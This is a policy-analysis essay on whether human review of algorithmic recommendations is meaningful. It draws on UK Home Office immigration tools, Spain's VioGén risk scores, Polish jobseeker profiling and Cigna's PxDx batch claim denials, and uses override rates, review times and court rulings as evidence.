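| Selections on the IPIC screen | One | Two |
| Written comment | None | Optional |
| Time to change the decision | 5 days | 20 days |
| Work in other systems | Enter the action; in the digital reporting module, set the person up | Update records so that the case doesn't come back |

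Privacy International gives no timings for this later work, but it could easily outweigh the extra menu choice. Suppose rejecting takes five seconds longer in IPIC and then requires two minutes of database updates, while accepting requires fifteen minutes to set up digital reporting. Rejecting would save the caseworker almost thirteen minutes. In the earlier model, the override cost c would be negative, and a caseworker who mildly agreed with a recommendation might reject it to avoid the work. This would be the reverse of a friction acceptance, and the log would record it as disagreement.

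Whether caseworkers reject a recommendation to avoid later work depends on who does that work. If a colleague sets up the digital reporting, the caseworker at the IPIC screen saves herself no work by rejecting. Timing also matters, because she has to deal with the menu immediately, while the setup comes later, perhaps on another day. So the manuals show that accepting is easier on the IPIC screen, but not that it is easier overall.

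### The complaint and the Home Office's reply

In a complaint filed on 18 August 2025, Privacy International argues that "design nudges" encourage caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, citing the two described above: the requirement to give a reason for rejecting a recommendation and the unequal time limits. It adds that the Home Office's wish to clear backlogs makes quick approval more tempting, and that the manuals barely explain how to review a case. To detain someone lawfully, for instance, officials have to weigh how soon removal is likely, what risk the person poses and how vulnerable they are. The caseworkers' instructions list where to find this information but don't explain how to weigh it.

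The Home Office had already answered much of this during an earlier dispute over Privacy International's request for documents. It told the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that staff consider each recommendation, that it encourages them to reject any action they think inappropriate, and that they have no targets for accepting or rejecting recommendations. It also said that IPIC only helps decide which cases staff should work on next.

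These positions conflict less than they seem to. Caseworkers can have no acceptance target and still be short of time, and those with long queues can clear them faster by accepting recommendations without checking. The menu also remains even if staff are encouraged to reject recommendations. The dispute is over how carefully staff review cases in practice, which can't be settled by describing the screen.

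In the sanctions module, managers must tell the team that maintains the business rules if "too many cases have been rejected", though the manual doesn't appear to define "too many". The Home Office could point out that a development team would discover a faulty rule through a run of rejections, but a caseworker might take the instruction as a hint not to reject very often. Managers also check a sample of both accepted and rejected cases and can reverse either decision, which is a safeguard against careless approval.

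Privacy International's complaint doesn't give an acceptance rate. The Home Office's evaluation noted an "increased accepted rate" compared with the previous way of working, and Privacy International treats this as a sign that the Home Office knew about the risk of rubber-stamping. Without the rates before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how large the increase was. Even with them, the cause would be unclear, because a tool that picked more suitable cases would also raise the rate. The Home Office could probably supply the figures, since managers can generate reports on all IPIC activity for periods of up to six months.

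Caseworkers do reject some recommendations. The law firm Duncan Lewis found examples in records that the Home Office had released to the firm's clients. Privacy International describes these as clear-cut cases, such as a person who couldn't leave without an emergency travel document, and argues that they show a superficial review. They also fit the earlier model, in which users override a recommendation when it is most obviously wrong. But one firm's client files are a poor sample, and clear-cut reasons are easier to recognise in a brief record than careful weighing of risk against ill health.

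A rejection rate would also leave out people whom IPIC never recommended. Managers can narrow the pool by age, nationality and other filters, for example to fill a charter flight to a particular country. Caseworkers see only the recommendations that remain, so they have no occasion to challenge someone's exclusion.

### Tag reviews with no option to end monitoring

Privacy International's complaint also covers the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, which the Home Office introduced in November 2022 for people it tracks by GPS while they are on immigration bail. The law requires the Home Office to monitor people facing deportation unless this would be impractical or breach their human rights. Its policy is to review each case every three months. Most of the information in the review form comes from databases or from what the caseworker enters, and the tool then makes one of two recommendations:

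- **Red:** keep the person on an ankle tag.
- **Green:** move the person to a non-fitted device, a handheld tracker with a fingerprint scanner that he must use several times a day.

The tool couldn't recommend ending monitoring. Privacy International's *ICO complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations* lists the three review forms that the Home Office disclosed, and none is for a person who should have no device. One is for keeping a person on a tag, another is for moving them to a non-fitted device, and the third is for someone who already has a non-fitted device.

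Caseworkers could override the tool by rejecting either recommendation. But suppose a caseworker reviews a man on an ankle tag and thinks nobody should be tracking him. The tool recommends the handheld device. If she rejects that, he may stay on the ankle tag, which she thinks is worse, so she accepts. The log records agreement with the tool, even though the form never offered her preferred option. Making rejection easier wouldn't help her, because the form would still lack that option.

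Caseworkers could still end monitoring, but they had to work outside the standard forms to do it, much as a doctor had to phone the blood bank when the software refused an order. The training materials included an instruction to consider whether monitoring should continue, but Privacy International found no guidance on how to end it while using the tool and no standard wording for such a decision. The published bail policy, by contrast, describes a support tool that can recommend a fitted device, a non-fitted device or no device.

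Some of the extra work also came before the recommendation appeared. To record that a person's vulnerability justified a change of device, a caseworker needed evidence and approval from a senior official (Grade 7 or above). Even if no specific high risk applied, she could continue the monitoring by choosing "other" from a menu.

The checks after a decision were also unequal. An authorising officer had to approve any decision to move someone to a handheld device, and could send it back. For a decision to keep the ankle tag, the materials mention only a report of the outcome and any feedback. So for a person on an ankle tag, accepting a green recommendation could take more work than rejecting it. The extra work seems to have depended on whether the caseworker wanted to relax the monitoring, not on whether she agreed with the tool, and a count of acceptances and rejections wouldn't show that.

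She had even less control over the harm score. The tool calculated it from the person's offence and placed it in one of five tiers, each with indicative minimum periods on each device. A score of 400 or more but below the top tier typically corresponded to a six-year prison sentence, and the indicative minimums were 12 months on an ankle tag and 30 months on a handheld device. The caseworker had to check that the minimum period was over, but Privacy International found no way for her to decide that the score was too high.

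### Sixteen endings in 1,768 reviews

The Home Office carried out 1,768 quarterly reviews between 22 May and 14 August 2023 and said it used the tool in all of them. It ended monitoring in 16 (0.9%). Privacy International cites this as evidence that human oversight was defective.

The 0.9% is an outcome rate, meaning the share of reviews that ended in a particular way. An override rate would require knowing what the tool recommended in each review and whether the caseworker followed it. Two invented offices with the same outcome rate show how far apart the two figures can be:

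| Invented office | Followed the tool | Chose the other device | Ended monitoring | Outcome rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,752 | 0 | 16 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Second | 1,352 | 400 | 16 | 0.9% | 23.5% |

In the second office, caseworkers rejected almost a quarter of the recommendations. The real tool never recommended ending monitoring, so if it made a recommendation in every review, all 16 decisions to end monitoring went against its advice. The override rate would then be at least 0.9%, but the published figures don't give a useful upper limit.

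The outcome rate also doesn't measure how much the missing option mattered. The law already makes monitoring the normal condition for this group, so reviews might rarely have ended it even if the form had offered a button to do so. A more useful comparison would be the rate among similar people before November 2022 or after the Home Office stopped using the tool. If 5% of those reviews ended monitoring, the forms would be a plausible cause of the drop. If only 1% did, the forms would have had little effect on the total, though they might still have mattered to particular people.

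The forms are better evidence for Privacy International's argument. It cites a High Court judgment, *ADL and Others*, under which the quarterly reviews are how the Home Office makes sure it isn't tagging people unlawfully. A review of whether someone should be monitored at all should let officials answer no on the form, even if they would rarely do so.

The Home Office says it dropped the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it saved effort. Privacy International doubts that the tool was dropped, partly because a May 2024 Home Office letter mentions a support tool in one man's case. The date of his review is hidden in the public version, so it may have happened before August 2023. The January 2025 bail policy also says officials "may have access" to such a tool, which doesn't make clear whether they do.

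### When human involvement counts as meaningful

These details of screen design matter legally. Privacy International's complaint relied on Article 22 of the UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, which gave people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it had legal or similarly significant effects. A decision may still count as solely automated even if an official clicks Accept. European guidelines from 2018 require human oversight to be meaningful rather than "just a token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

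Privacy International relies on three European rulings to show what this means in practice:

- In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber dismissed drivers whom its software suspected of fraud. Uber said that staff reviewed each case. The court called the review little more than a "symbolic act", because it didn't cover all the relevant information, the drivers had no chance to respond, and Uber hadn't shown that the reviewers had the necessary knowledge.
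- The Italian data protection authority found that the delivery company Foodinho assigned jobs by a solely automated process, even though employees had set the algorithm's parameters. Privacy International draws the same conclusion about caseworkers who only type data into the tag tool.
- In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision although a bank made the final choice, because a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases".

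The SCHUFA ruling comes close to using an override rate as a legal test. If a bank nearly always follows the score, the score is in effect the decision, whether the bank's staff agree with it, trust it or want to save time. The Amsterdam judges looked instead at what reviewers examined and what they were able to do. The two approaches can lead to different results. Under the first test, a careful reviewer who seldom overrode an excellent tool might fail, and a careless one who rejected cases at random would pass.

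Under the second approach, the tag tool looks more vulnerable than IPIC. If caseworkers could neither correct the harm score nor end monitoring through the standard review, they lacked authority over part of the decision. IPIC's users can reject any recommendation, and their instructions direct them to other databases. Privacy International therefore has to argue that the caseworkers' review isn't meaningful because guidance and training are limited, the people affected can't make their case, and the screen favours acceptance. That argument is harder to make without evidence of how caseworkers behave.

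The Home Office can point to a November 2024 decision in the dispute over documents, in which the ICO found that IPIC "is not an automated decision-making tool" and involves no profiling. But the ICO was applying freedom of information law, gave no reasons for the finding and didn't examine the quality of the human review. In its own data protection assessment, the Home Office accepts that IPIC does involve profiling. After the 2025 complaint, Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement* reported that the regulator was looking into the claims. Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop using personal data in the two tools or, failing that, to bring them within the law. The group's earlier complaint about GPS tagging led to a formal warning.

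The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced Article 22 in UK law with Articles 22A to 22D, which put the test into statute. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act doesn't list what a reviewer has to do, but ministers can make regulations about which kinds of involvement count.

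The Act also lets organisations make significant decisions solely by automated means in many more circumstances, provided that they tell people, let them respond and contest the result, and offer human intervention. It keeps stricter limits for sensitive data such as health and ethnicity. Privacy International argues that both tools use such data and would break the new rules too, so it still matters for the Home Office whether a caseworker's click counts as meaningful human involvement.

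The EU's AI Act, which doesn't bind the Home Office, deals more directly with interface design. Article 14 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output, and the design must help them stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, which is close to induced agreement. Article 14 doesn't expressly require that rejecting a recommendation be as easy as accepting it, so any added friction falls under the general requirement for effective oversight.

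Those duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law has postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists by field, including some in migration and border control, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Even in an EU country, Article 14 might not apply to a tool like IPIC, because the Act's definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people.

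## Police risk scores in Spain and jobseeker profiles in Poland

Outsiders don't know how often Home Office caseworkers reject a recommendation, but figures have been published for two other European systems. Spanish police officers reportedly changed about 5% of the risk levels that software assigned to victims of partner violence, and Polish job-centre clerks reportedly changed 0.58% of the profiles that decided what help an unemployed person could get. In both systems, officials also entered the answers that produced the recommendation, so they could change the result by changing an answer, and this would not be counted as an override.

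### How VioGén sets a risk level

Spain's Interior Ministry launched VioGén in 2007 to track cases of violence against women by partners or former partners and estimate the risk of another attack. Police had used it for more than 7.1 million risk assessments by January 2025, according to the Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad's *Instrucción 1/2025* (2025), the protocol now in force. The Boletín Oficial del Estado's *Convenio entre la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad y la Comunidad Autónoma* (2026) adds units from the region of Extremadura to the system.

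When a woman reports an attack, an officer fills in a form about her, the man and the violence. *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022), by Eticas, a Spanish group that audits algorithms, describes the version introduced in March 2019. The officer marks each of 35 risk indicators as present or not. The software adds up the weights of those present and converts the total into a risk level, which determines what protection the police must provide. At "low" this includes an occasional phone call, and at "extreme" the police watch over the woman permanently. Officers later reassess each case with a second form, and do so more often when the level is high.

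The final step is a default-acceptance interface. *La valoración policial del riesgo de violencia contra la mujer pareja*, a book from around 2018 about the system, explains that the officer sees a summary of the answers on screen and indicates whether she agrees with the automatic result. If she disagrees, she assigns another level and gives her reasons.

### An old count of agreement

Eticas's audit takes the 95% agreement rate from a 2014 study by Zurita Bayona. The book cites Zurita too, and AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* also traces the figure to a 2014 study, so all three appear to rest on a single count. The police replaced the form in 2016 and again in 2019, so the 95% figure does not measure the current system, though it may still be roughly right.

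At one point Eticas writes that 95% of officers did not change the score, but 95% is the share of assessments in which the score was unchanged. Most officers may change a score occasionally, or a few officers may change scores often.

The figure may also combine first assessments, made when a woman comes to the station, with routine follow-ups. Suppose officers change 4 of 20 first assessments and 1 of 80 follow-ups. They agree with 95% of the results overall, but with only 80% in first assessments.

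### Up but not down

Eticas reports that officers can raise the automatic level but never lower it, and the 2025 protocol confirms this for the current system. The book doesn't mention this limit and says that an officer who disagrees assigns the level she considers most appropriate, so it is unclear whether the limit applied to the assessments behind the 95% figure.

If it did, the 5% counts only officers who thought a level was too low and acted on it. An officer who thinks a level is too high can't record that, just as Home Office caseworkers couldn't choose to end monitoring on the standard forms. In an invented example, an officer handles 100 assessments and thinks the level is too low in 12 and too high in 8:

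| What the software allows | Overrides in the log | Results she changes |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in both directions, no reasons needed | 20 | 20 |
| Increases only, no reasons needed | 12 | 12 |
| Increases only, with reasons | 5 | 5 |
| Increases only, with reasons, but she can also edit her answers | 2 | 14 |

She disagrees with 20 results in every row. In the last row, she goes back and edits her answers in 12 cases and formally raises the level in 2 more.

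The one-way rule probably hides less disagreement in Spain than the example suggests, because 45% of active cases at the end of 2021 were at the lowest level, "unappreciated", which no officer could have lowered under any rule. Another 42% were at "low". Officers also can't raise an "extreme" result, but only 0.02% of cases were at that level.

The rule also lets officers correct the more dangerous mistake, a level that is too low. That mistake can leave a woman without protection, while a level that is too high uses up police time. Techdirt's *Spain Is Using AI For Domestic Violence Risk Assessment* (2024) quotes a New York Times report on Lobna Hemid, whose case VioGén rated "low" in Madrid in 2022. The police accepted the result, although an officer could have raised the level that night, and seven weeks later her husband killed her. The one-way rule therefore can't explain why officers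 so rarely raised a level, which is the part of the 95% that matters most for women's safety.

The Basque police use a different tool with the same restriction. In AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country*, an officer named Fernandez says that they can't reduce the assessment but "normally increase" it. This is one officer's impression, not a count, but it suggests that the override rate isn't necessarily low when officers can only raise the assessment.

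### The ministry's position and VioGén 2

According to the ministry's 2025 protocol, the estimate doesn't rest on the algorithm alone, and the officer makes the final decision "in agreement or disagreement" with it. The protocol also states that the software doesn't learn from data and that its cut-off points don't change as police use it. The Star's *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), which carries the New York Times report, notes that the government has refused to make the algorithm available for an outside audit and has not released comprehensive data on how well the system works.

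The new protocol and software, VioGén 2, took effect on 30 June 2025. The ministry abolished the "unappreciated" level, partly because some women the police had placed there later suffered serious attacks. The remaining levels are low, medium, high and extreme.

This makes override rates from before and after the change hard to compare. An officer who raised a case from "unappreciated" to "low" was overriding the software, but now the same case starts at "low" and she has nothing to change. If many of the old overrides were of that kind, the rate will fall even if officers are no more inclined to agree with the software.

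VioGén 2 keeps the one-way rule and states when officers may use it. After a first assessment, an officer may raise the level if she sees signs of danger that the form's indicators don't reflect. For example, she can raise it if she learns that the man has just bought a one-way ticket to the woman's town and nothing on the form covers this. But if she thinks the formula gives too little weight to death threats, which the form does cover, the wording gives her no clear ground for an override. She may then accept a result she disagrees with, even if giving reasons would take no time.

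### Changing an answer instead of the level

The officer can also change the result by filling in the first form again. Under the 2025 protocol, police complete this form as many times as necessary until they send the case file to the court, for up to 72 hours. Only the last version goes into the file.

The ministry has good reason to allow a second attempt, because officers start with incomplete information and can later replace some of the "don't know" answers. But an officer who sees "low" and thinks it should be "medium" could also change her answer to a doubtful question to "yes". The software would then produce the level she wanted and prompt her to confirm it. She could also change answers to get a lower level, which the rule against lowering a level is supposed to prevent.

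Changing a few answers could raise a case's risk level. In the 2016 version of the form, "medium" began just above 21.9 points. The 39 indicators added up to a maximum of about 77 points, or roughly 2 each on average. One more "yes" on an indicator of average weight would therefore have moved a case with 20.5 points to "medium".

Nobody seems to have counted how often officers do this. The book's discussion of the follow-up form offers a faint hint, because the spread of cases across the risk levels differed from what the designers found during validation. The book calls this unsurprising, since specialist officers fill in most of these forms and use the system according to "their best judgement and experience". That could mean that some officers choose their answers to reach a particular level, or that they assess the indicators more accurately. If the ministry keeps the earlier versions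 of each form, it could check how often officers changed an answer after seeing the result, and whether new information had come in.

### Why officers might agree so often

Accurate scores are a weak explanation for the 95% agreement rate. The book reports that the 2016 form predicted new violence in a fresh sample of 7,147 cases, but officers were using an older form when Zurita counted how often they agreed with the score. The team that revised the older form worked from the premise that no empirical studies in Spain showed which indicators were associated with new violence. Eticas also points out that most research on VioGén comes from people who helped develop it.

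A better explanation is that the officer's answers already reflect her own view. She has spoken to the woman and perhaps to witnesses, and she decides whether what she heard amounts to, say, "exaggerated jealousy". If she thinks the woman is in serious danger, she will probably answer "yes" to doubtful items, and the result will tend to match her opinion. She would then have formed that opinion largely without the score's help, but her agreement wouldn't be an independent check on the score. Staff at Allegheny County's hotline, who overrode a pre-set decision much more often, had no such influence on the score.

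The effort of writing down reasons should rarely stop an officer who is seriously worried, because the stakes are high, but it could more easily discourage an unsure officer from moving a case up one level. Eticas cites research suggesting that officers relied more on the automatic result when the Covid-19 pandemic increased their workload. The effort of writing reasons could explain this, but so could having less time to form their own opinions. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk* recommends that officers provide a justification alongside the score. Requiring one whether or not officers agree with the score would remove most of the extra effort of disagreeing.

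A higher risk level also creates more work for police after the assessment. For a "medium" case, they have to patrol occasionally near the woman's home and workplace, and accompany her to court if they see a risk. The station may not have enough staff for this, and an officer who knows that might hesitate to raise the level.

Fear of blame is harder to assess. It gives officers a reason to accept a "low" score, because they can blame the software if the woman is attacked again. But the system only lets them raise the level, and they are unlikely to get into trouble for being too careful. Eticas concludes that officers are delegating the decision to the system. Some may be, but the rate of agreement can't establish this, because officers supplied the answers used to calculate the score.

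### Three profiles for the unemployed in Poland

Poland used its profiling tool from 2014 to 2019, according to GISWatch's *Algorithms deciding the future of social rights* (2019). A job-centre clerk interviewed the unemployed person at a computer and entered the answers. Each answer was worth between 0 and 8 points, and the total determined which of three profiles the person got. Eticas' *Polish Ministry of Labour and Social Policy profiles unemployed people* reports that the tool used 24 questions to assess how far the person was from the labour market and how ready they were to enter or return to it.

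A jobseeker's profile limited what they could apply for. HIIG, a German internet research institute, reports that 2% of jobseekers were in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. People in the third had less chance of getting help, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that single mothers, people with disabilities and rural residents were more likely to be placed in it.

Clerks could replace the profile that the software returned, though HIIG says the rules made a person's category difficult to change. Accounts of the system often say that clerks replaced the profile in 0.58% of cases, but that figure is unconfirmed, as are the period and number of profiles behind it. It is safer to conclude only that clerks seldom made formal changes.

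### Time, justification and trust

The same accounts usually give three reasons: clerks were short of time, they feared having to justify a change, and they trusted the tool to be objective. The first two would lead to friction acceptances, and the third would lead to induced agreement.

Trust in the profiling can't have been universal. In an official evaluation cited by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres said it was useless in their daily work, and 80% wanted the system changed. These were the views of offices rather than individual clerks, and a clerk may dislike a tool without disputing a particular profile. Still, the ministry could not have learned from an override rate of around 1% that so many offices were dissatisfied.

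Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021), in *Are the algorithms misleading?*, found serious faults in the Polish scores. They conclude that the data on unemployed people were unreliable, and that the designers misapplied a psychometric model and fitted the formula to their prior assumptions rather than to the results of analysis. Accuracy is therefore an even weaker explanation for acceptance of the scores in Poland than in Spain, although clerks who didn't know about the faults could still have believed the scores.

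According to *Human in the loop*, the Austrian Academy of Sciences' announcement of a talk by Sztandar-Sztanderska, she has evidence that frontline staff relied too heavily on the tool. In *How Context Matters* (2025), she identifies four kinds of influence on how clerks oversaw it: policy, organisation, professionalism and technology. The screen is mainly a matter of technology, so a better design might have changed less than one would expect from the 0.58%.

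Polish clerks could also affect the outcome by choosing which answers to record. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible replies, and several could be true of the same person. A man might have been caring for his mother, have a bad back and live far from a bus stop. If the replies carried different points, a clerk who wanted to keep him out of the third profile could pick the most favourable of those that applied.

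She might not need to see the points to guess which reply that was. *What Makes an Ideal Unemployed Person?* argues that the questions and scoring show which attitudes and behaviour the state considered desirable, and an experienced clerk could probably work out many of these. Such choices might be one source of the unreliable data, along with hurried interviews and jobseekers who had learned what to say. A clerk who chose answers this way would have no reason to override the profile afterwards, so her office could report an override rate of zero.

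### The end of Polish profiling

Poland's Human Rights Commissioner challenged the system in the Constitutional Tribunal. AlgorithmWatch describes the main objection as rather formal, namely that parliament should have set out in law what data the tool could use instead of leaving this to the government. The Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and the government dropped the tool the following year. Because the main objection was about parliament's role, the case didn't settle whether the clerks' review of each profile was meaningful.

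## Batch sign-off of insurance denials at Cigna

Patients are suing Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, in federal court in California over doctors who signed off on software's recommendations in batches. Nobody outside the company seems to know how often these doctors overrode the software, but reporters obtained figures for how long the doctors spent on each claim.

### From paying by default to denying in bulk

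In March 2023, the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum published an investigation based on internal Cigna documents and interviews with former staff. ProPublica explains that before an insurer rejects a claim on medical grounds, a nurse typically screens it and a company doctor, called a medical director, reviews it. This process can cost a few hundred dollars, about as much as many routine tests, so Cigna used to pay the cheaper claims without looking at them.

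PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", made these claims cheap to reject. Alan Muney, a former paediatrician whom Cigna brought in to find savings in 2010, drew up a list with his team of tests and procedures, with the illnesses for which Cigna would accept each one. A claim for something on the list then goes through these steps:

1. The patient has the test, and her own doctor bills Cigna with a code for the test and a code for the diagnosis.
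2. Software compares the two codes with the list.
3. If they match, Cigna pays automatically.
4. If they don't, the software flags the claim for denial and sends it to a medical director.
5. The medical director signs a batch of denials electronically, and the patient gets a letter with that doctor's name on it.

Former employees told the reporters that medical directors signed without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said, adding that 50 claims took about 10 seconds. Two former doctors said the claims routed for denial lacked basic facts such as the patient's gender.

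This is the one-click approval of the invented benefits office, except that one click approves dozens of files. The investigation doesn't describe how a doctor would remove a single claim from a batch, so we don't know how many clicks an override takes. But she would have to open and read the file to find a reason to remove it, which takes minutes rather than a fraction of a second.

The earlier model also fits the insurer. When rejecting a claim cost a few hundred dollars, Cigna paid claims it would rather have refused, a kind of friction acceptance. PxDx removed most of that cost. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. It was then paying every claim for the test without review, and it estimated in a company presentation that the change would lead it to refuse more than 17,800 claims a year and save about $2.4 million. Cigna added the test. Thousands of claims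 a year that would have been paid were now expected to be denied, only because the default for unreviewed claims had changed from payment to denial.

### 1.2 seconds a claim

Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to the documents. That comes to about 100 hours of work in total. At five minutes per claim, the same denials would have taken 25,000 hours, or 78 doctors working full time for the two months.

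Every month Cigna also sent its medical directors a scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared. ProPublica gives the totals of three of them for early 2022. The table assumes 40 working days of eight hours:

| Medical director | Denials in two months | Denials per working day | Total time at 1.2 seconds each | Most time possible per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 121,000 | about 3,000 | 40 hours | 10 seconds |
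| Second | over 80,000 | about 2,000 | 27 hours | 14 seconds |
| Third | over 63,000 | about 1,600 | 21 hours | 18 seconds |

The last column shows how long each doctor could have spent on a claim if she had done nothing else all day. Even then, the first doctor would have had under ten seconds to open a medical record, read it and decide. These times don't depend on the 1.2-second figure, which matters because ProPublica doesn't explain how Cigna calculated it.

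Some claims may have received a careful review, but the 1.2-second average limits how many. If a doctor spent two minutes on one claim in a hundred and no time on the rest, her average would be 1.2 seconds, so at most 1% of the claims can have received two minutes or more. In general, the share that received at least t seconds can't exceed 1.2/t. For five minutes, the limit is 0.4%, or about 1,200 of the 300,000 claims.

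### Time as evidence when the override rate is missing

The former doctors said that the scorecards counted denials, so the figures leave out any claims that medical directors decided to pay. If the directors overrode the software in 20% of cases, they would have rejected 75,000 of 375,000 recommendations, leaving the 300,000 denials. That override rate would be higher than the hospital doctors' for default palliative care, but it would be weak evidence of independent judgement, because the directors would still have spent only 1.2 seconds on each denial.

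An override rate measures how often reviewers depart from the software's recommendation, but not how much review each case could have received, which is limited by the time spent on it. Allegheny County's screeners spent about half an hour on a referral before they saw its score, so they could have had their own reasons for a decision even if they had agreed with the score every time. A medical director who hasn't opened a patient's file has no opinion about that patient to compare with the software's recommendation.

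For the same reason, most of these sign-offs were probably closer to the caseworker's clicking Accept without looking than to friction acceptances. Making it easier to remove a claim from the batch wouldn't change much unless something also led the doctor to read the claim.

If a doctor has a file open for only a very short time, she can't have read it, but a long time doesn't prove that she did, because she could have left it open while she ate lunch.

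How much a short review time matters also depends on what the doctor is supposed to check. If the only check is whether a diagnosis code is on a list, the software has already done it and a second look adds nothing. A medical director might have studied the list once, agreed that it was sound, and seen no need to revisit it for each patient. Relying on that single judgement about the rule can be reasonable for a procedure such as a chemical peel, but it becomes a problem when the right answer depends on something the codes leave out, or when the insurer has promised that a doctor will decide each case.

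### Cigna's account of PxDx

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". When reporters asked whether PxDx lets its doctors reject claims without examining them, the company said the description was "incorrect" but repeatedly declined to give details. In July 2023, Cigna described the system as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm" (Cigna, 2023).

In a fuller statement on its website, Cigna says that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, such as dermabrasion and vitamin D tests, and that the system speeds up payment to doctors. It says the check doesn't stop anyone from getting care because it happens after treatment, and that most patients pay nothing extra after a denial because providers in its network shouldn't bill them for it. Cigna adds that Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, rejects claims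 with the wrong codes in a similar way, that savings go to Cigna's clients, and that its medical directors have no incentive to deny claims.

Cigna also says that it automatically approves and pays 94% of the claims that go through PxDx. The software pays those claims without involving a doctor, so the figure doesn't show how lenient the doctors are. If the rate was also 94% in early 2022, the 300,000 denials were the remaining 6% of about 5 million claims. The doctors' override rate would have to be calculated from that 6%, and Cigna hasn't published it.

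Most of these points describe considerable limits on the harm a denial does, but they don't address whether doctors review the claims. Cigna says in its statement that medical directors "review the claims where codes don't match" and can discuss a decision with the patient's doctor. Muney, who helped design the system, told reporters that "PXDX stuff is not reviewed by a doc or nurse or anything like that." Both accounts could be true if Cigna counts the signature as a review.

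ProPublica also reports some disagreement about the system's purpose. Ron Howrigon, a former Cigna executive who now helps doctors in disputes with insurers, pointed out that the company had been paying these claims before. The plan for the nerve test supports his point, at least for that test, because software can't speed up the approval of claims that Cigna was already paying without review.

### Few appeals

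A patient who thinks a denial is wrong can appeal, first to Cigna and then, under some plans, to an outside reviewer. Nick van Terheyden, a doctor in Maryland, did both. He had bone pain, his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency, and a $350 blood test in 2021 confirmed it. Cigna refused to pay, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent doctor read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid.

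The symptoms that justified the test were in his file, but a doctor signing denials in bulk would not have seen them. The second Cigna doctor did refer to his records and still reached the wrong answer, so opening the file does not guarantee a good decision.

An internal Cigna document estimated that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, patients would appeal 15,000 of the 300,000 denials. The share may be smaller across US insurers. PBS News Hour cites federal data showing that customers appealed about 0.2% of the more than 49 million denials in 2021.

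An appeal is how a patient overrides a denial, and the same model applies. She appeals only if the money at stake is worth the letters, phone calls and months of waiting to her. PxDx covers tests that typically cost a few hundred dollars, which is enough to annoy people but often too little to fight over. Howrigon said that "patients will grumble but still write a check." Other patients have no bill to contest because the provider absorbs the loss. Some denials are surely correct too, but we can't tell how many from a 5% appeal rate.

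Appeal outcomes are more informative, but no reversal rate for PxDx seems to be public. The nearest figure comes from the chair of a congressional committee that asked Cigna for documents in May 2023. ProPublica reports the chair's statement that members of Cigna's private Medicare plans appealed about one in five refusals to authorise treatment in advance, and that about 80% of the appealed refusals were overturned. That means about 16 of every 100 refusals were reversed. This is a minimum for the number that were wrong, because 80 of every 100 were never appealed. Applying the 80% reversal rate to all refusals would overstate the errors, since people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. These decisions were also made before treatment and often concerned more expensive care, so they may be a poor guide to denials of vitamin D tests.

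Counting appeals also misses claims that doctors correct and resubmit. Cigna tells doctors that the software will automatically pay a denied claim if they resubmit it with an updated diagnosis code. The doctor gets a different result by changing the input, as a Spanish police officer does by changing an answer on the risk form, and nobody records a disagreement.

### The case in California

Several patients sued Cigna in July 2023 on behalf of members whose claims it had denied through PxDx. Cigna (2024) asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it rested on a misunderstanding and that PxDx only checks whether a plan covers a treatment.

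In its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the court allowed part of the case to continue. The patients argued that the plan documents promise that a medical director will decide whether care is medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used the system. Judge Dale Drozd rejected that reading, holding that the plan's wording doesn't allow an algorithm to make the decision while a doctor merely "pushes the button".

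In the ruling, Drozd also treated time per case as evidence. California's Health and Safety Code allows only a licensed physician or another competent, licensed health professional to deny a request for care as medically unnecessary. Drozd reasoned that if doctors spend an average of 1.2 seconds on a request, they can't even oversee the algorithm. He therefore concluded, without needing an override rate, that the patients had adequately alleged a violation.

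At this stage a judge assumes that the patients' allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that covered their treatment. Three of the six patients, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung, after whom the case is named, could not challenge PxDx because Cigna produced evidence, which they didn't rebut, that it had denied their insurance claims in other ways.

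In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds and again denied that PxDx is an algorithm. But it admitted using the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary, a decision that California law reserves for clinicians.

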